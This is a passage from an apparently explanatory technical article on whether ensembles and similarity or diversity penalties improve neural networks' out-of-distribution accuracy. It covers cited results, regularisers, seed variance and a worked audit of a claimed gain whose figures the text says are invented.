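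| Trained on ImageNet | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | iNaturalist probe | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 23.5 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four networks, joined and trained as one | 94 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four networks, trained separately and then joined | 94 | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
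| Ten networks, trained separately and then joined | 235 | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

Four small networks beat the double-width network by 9.2 points on iNaturalist, with the same number of parameters and only 0.6 points more accuracy on ImageNet. They also beat the quadruple-width network by 7.8 points, although that network had four times as many parameters and was slightly more accurate on ImageNet. It gives the probe about as many features as the four small networks together, so the number of features can't explain the 7.8-point gap.

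The fourth row is an even closer control, because it differs from the row below only in that its four parts were trained together. It scored 4.7 points lower on iNaturalist. When Zhang and Bottou tested the parts one at a time, they found that one accounted for nearly all of the network's performance. Once one part has learned enough features to classify the training images, learning more features in the others does little to improve the fit to those images.

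Zhang and Bottou's theory explains why the advantage is so much larger on new data. If two networks are both as good as possible on the training distribution, a linear classifier can't do better there with both representations than with either one alone. On the cow and camel training pictures, for example, adding an animal feature to a background feature doesn't improve the classifier. But the theorem applies only to the distribution on which the networks are optimal. In pictures of cows on sand, the classifier may need the animal feature to get the answer right.

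Yang and colleagues report that a similar method improves transfer accuracy on ResNets by 9% with no extra pretraining computation, which makes it harder to attribute the benefit to more computing. They also give a small example of how a network can lose features even when the training data contain the target task. The example has two features, with positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes. The best line misclassifies the rarest of the four points and needs only one feature to classify the other three correctly. A network that keeps only that feature can't do a later task that depends on the other.

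Yunis found the same pattern with smaller photographs. A ResNet-18 with four times the usual width scored 25.1% on the CIFAR-100 probe, while an ensemble of ten ordinary ones scored 29.8%, even though the wide network had more parameters and used more computing. In language modelling, six small Transformers predicted Wikipedia better than one model three times as wide, though they did slightly worse on stories like those in their training data. A random ensemble is therefore a demanding baseline, and beating only a single large network doesn't show that a diversity penalty works.

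### Is it just a better classifier?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues argue that the out-of-distribution performance of ensembles mostly follows from their in-distribution performance. If this is right, an ensemble may do better on shifted data simply because it is a better classifier, and a single network with the same in-distribution accuracy might do just as well.

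To check whether an ensemble's out-of-distribution (OOD) gain is larger than its in-distribution gain would predict, a researcher can train ordinary networks of several sizes and plot their OOD accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. Suppose each extra point in distribution goes with two extra points OOD. An ensemble that gains one point in distribution and two points OOD then follows the trend. If it gains four points OOD instead, two of them need another explanation.

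Zhang and Bottou's results don't fit this account, since their four networks far outperformed a larger network with about the same ImageNet accuracy. But their probes learned from labels in the new dataset, whereas a deep ensemble normally averages its members' predictions. A probe can use a feature that every member's last layer ignores, which averaging can't do. So both could be right, because random ensembles may contain many extra features even if averaging their predictions gives little special protection.

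*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows that making the members of an ensemble more alike can improve it. They trained language models with 1.8 billion parameters on a fixed set of 100 million tokens, saving many copies at intervals along a few training runs. After an initial period, each new copy learned partly from the correct next tokens and partly from the previous copy's predicted probabilities, which is a matching penalty on outputs. The penalty reduced the disagreement between successive copies, but removing it raised the ensemble's loss from 3.003 to 3.028. The penalty had improved each copy enough to outweigh the lost diversity.

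Diversity still mattered. When the ensemble was limited to eight copies, weights learned on held-out text gave a better ensemble than choosing the eight copies with the lowest individual losses. Only two copies appeared in both ensembles, because the learned weighting gave more weight to some copies that were worse individually but covered the others' mistakes. However, all these losses are on text from the training distribution. The full method also beat a random ensemble by an average of 1.3 points on three question-answering benchmarks, but these didn't test a particular distribution shift, and the standard error on each was about one point.

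Matching compute takes some care, because a random ensemble of undertrained networks would be much too easy to beat. Mandal and colleagues found that with a total of four passes through the data, splitting the budget between models steadily raised the loss, from 3.365 for one model trained for four passes to 3.501 for two models trained for two passes each and 3.687 for four models trained for one pass each. With 256 passes, training eight models for 32 passes each worked well, and gave a better ensemble than sixteen models trained for 16 passes each.

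*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) mathematically compares the two options, a wider model and more models of the original width. It lets each option stop training at any point within the computing budget, and the best stopping point differs from the one that would minimise the loss if computing were unlimited. For a fair comparison, the researcher should choose the baseline's stopping point in the same way. The researcher should also report how much computing the finished system needs, because an ensemble of ten has to run ten networks on every new picture.

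### How many seeds?

Results on Camelyon17 show that a single run can be very misleading. Zhang and Bottou ran their final training on the three training hospitals from several starting points, five times from each. The table gives the mean accuracy at the fifth hospital and the standard deviation between runs, with settings chosen on the training hospitals.

| Starting point | Accuracy |
|---|---|
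| One ordinary network | 66.6% ± 9.8 |
| Two ordinary networks, joined | 74.3% ± 8.0 |
| Five ordinary networks, joined | 75.0% ± 2.7 |
| Twenty ordinary networks, joined | 76.5% ± 0.5 |
| Two ordinary networks, compressed into one | 66.9% ± 4.8 |
| Twenty ordinary networks, compressed into one | 73.2% ± 2.3 |
| Bonsai with two rounds, compressed into one | 78.2% ± 2.6 |

The ordinary networks' results have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so the average of five has a standard error of 4.4 points. An experiment comparing two methods this variable would need about 170 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Choosing the settings on the fourth hospital raised the ordinary network's average from 66.6% to 70.2%, but five runs are far too few to tell whether this was more than luck.

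Combining twenty ordinary networks into an ensemble added almost ten points, even though they were trained without any penalty. Comparing a penalised ensemble only with a single network could therefore lead a researcher to credit the penalty with that whole gain. When an ensemble is tested over several seeds, every member has to be retrained for each seed, because ensembles that share members will look more consistent than they are.

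The compressed versions are useful for the fifth step. Zhang and Bottou made them by training one network to predict the outputs of all the others, so that its representation had to include what each of them had learned. With twenty networks, the resulting single network of ordinary size kept about two-thirds of the gain. *Bonsai*, an earlier method, compresses networks in the same way but first trains them on adversarially reweighted data so that they learn different features. Its two rounds did much better than two ordinary networks and slightly better than twenty. This is good evidence that deliberate diversity can help out of distribution, although Bonsai gets that diversity by reweighting the training examples and doesn't penalise similarity.

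Comparing results from separate papers is no substitute for running the baseline again, because the difference between two experimental set-ups can easily be larger than the effect of a penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 80.3% for ordinary training on Camelyon17, 13.7 points above Zhang and Bottou's figure and higher than any result in the table.

### Penalties that need only one network

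A similarity penalty should also be tested against regularisers that don't compare networks. These don't require training or running a reference network, and some address the shortcut problem quite directly.

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) begin by observing that a network may represent a simple feature many times. They trained a small network to tell the digits 1 and 5 apart, with the 1s in shades of red and the 5s in shades of green. Of the 32 units in its last hidden layer, 26 closely tracked the colour and only four tracked the shape.

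Suppose a network that distinguishes cows from camels has five copies of the background feature and one of the animal feature, each with a value of 1 for cow or grass and −1 for camel or sand. The linear classifier that separates the training pictures by the widest margin gives all six the same weight. For a cow on sand, five features indicate camel and one indicates cow, so the network classifies it as a camel even though it represents the animal correctly.

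Their *feature reconstruction regulariser* makes the last layer preserve more of what the network represents:

total loss = task loss + λ||f(x) − T(Wf(x))||

Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's representation, Wf(x) gives the class scores, and T is a small extra model trained to reconstruct the representation from those scores. If the scores depended only on the background, T couldn't reconstruct the animal feature, so the penalty encourages the last layer to use both the background and the animal.

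Addepalli and colleagues proved that, in a simple case like this one, the penalty gives all the copies together the same weight as the single other feature. This is an improvement, but it produces a tie for a cow on sand, because the penalty corrects for the number of copies and doesn't identify which feature is right. On the coloured digits, the penalty raised accuracy with random colours from 59.1% to 64.9% (guessing would give about 50%) and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 99.9% to 99.6%.

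The penalty can also backfire if it acts on the whole network from the start. The network could satisfy it by representing only copies of one simple feature, which are easy to reconstruct. Addepalli and colleagues avoid this by first training only the last layer with the penalty, then freezing that layer while they adjust the rest. On partly artificial datasets, they report a gain of 15% in the most favourable case.

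*Invariance* penalties use training data from several known environments and favour representations that relate to the labels in the same way in all of them. If 95% of cows stand on grass at one farm and 70% at another, the link between grass and cows varies, so the penalty can discourage the network from relying on grass. If every cow stands on grass at every farm, the link doesn't vary and the penalty doesn't help.

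Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, argue that invariance isn't enough, because a complicated representation can match the training environments and still fail in a new one. They prove the bound

test error ≤ average training error + κ + αε

where κ is how much the representations of a class differ between training environments, and ε is how far the new environment is from the nearest training one. The factor α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far apart the network can place two inputs, so a smoother representation has a smaller α. To reduce it, they mix pictures from different environments and penalise the network if small changes to these mixtures change their representations a lot.

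Adding this penalty to several invariance methods improved their results on various datasets, but the bound supports it less strongly than it appears to. A network must place cows and camels far apart to classify them accurately. With two classes and an average training error of 5%, α must be at least 0.9, so smoothing can reduce the last term by at most a tenth. In the cow example, where the test backgrounds never occur with that animal in training, ε is 1 and the bound allows almost any error. If the penalty helps in practice, the bound probably doesn't capture the main reason.

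The best-known warning about such methods came in 2020 from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who compared them on DomainBed, a benchmark made up of datasets with several environments each. Once they tuned plain training carefully, it matched the specialised methods. Zhang and Bottou cite this benchmark when they call the performance of invariance methods "wanting", and their own results on Camelyon17 are consistent with this. From an ordinary starting point, vREx, an invariance method that penalises differences in loss between the training hospitals, scored 69.6% and plain training scored 66.6%, a difference that means very little given the variation between runs. Starting from twenty joined networks, vREx scored 76.4% and plain training 76.5%.

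Addepalli and colleagues reported improvements of up to three points over earlier specialised methods on DomainBed, but those results are several years old and don't show how newer methods compare with tuned plain training. Anyone proposing a similarity penalty should therefore include plain training in the same experiment, with its own search over weight decay and learning rate.

### Auditing a claimed gain of 3 points

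Suppose two research groups each report that a CKA diversity penalty adds 3 points of OOD accuracy (all figures in this example are invented). Each group trained an ensemble of five networks with the penalty and compared it with a random ensemble of five on photographs of cows and camels with the backgrounds swapped.

An auditor repeats each comparison with ten new pairs of ensembles, correcting one problem at a time:

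| Comparison | Group A's gain | Group B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| As announced, from one run | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Settings chosen on a different shift, with equal tuning for the baseline | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Random ensemble given the same computing budget | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Adjusted for in-distribution accuracy | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gain | −0.2 to 1.2 | 1.9 to 3.3 |
| One penalised network compared with one ordinary network | −0.4 | −0.2 |

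Group A had tried 20 settings and reported the one that did best on the test photographs. If an ensemble's accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of 20 equally good settings will look about 1.3 points better than it is, which accounts for the first drop. Group B had chosen its settings using photographs from another source, and its gain shrank by only 0.2 points when the auditor tuned the baseline properly.

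The penalty also requires extra computation. Running a frozen network forwards takes roughly a third as much computation as a full training step. Group A compared each new network with all the earlier ones, which meant ten extra forward passes across the five networks, or about 3.3 extra training runs. The same total computation could train a random ensemble of eight, which was 0.5 points better than a random ensemble of five. Group B compared each new network with one randomly chosen earlier network per batch. This added only 1.3 training runs, enough to train a sixth random network, and using six random networks as the baseline instead of five reduced the gain by 0.2 points.

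Group A's ensemble was also 0.35 points more accurate than the larger random ensemble on ordinary photographs. Among ordinary networks of different sizes, each additional point of in-distribution accuracy was associated with two more points on the swapped photographs, so this difference explains another 0.7 points of the gain. Group B's two ensembles were equally accurate in distribution, so their comparison needed no adjustment.

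Both sets of differences had a standard deviation of about 1 point across the ten pairs, which gives a margin of 0.7 points either way. Group A's remaining gain could easily be zero. Group B's is probably real, but the last row shows that its penalised networks were slightly worse than ordinary ones when used alone, so the penalty improved the ensemble without making a typical network generalise better. Before crediting the gain to different features, Group B should also check that its networks' errors overlap less on the swapped photographs, since a low CKA alone could come from padding.
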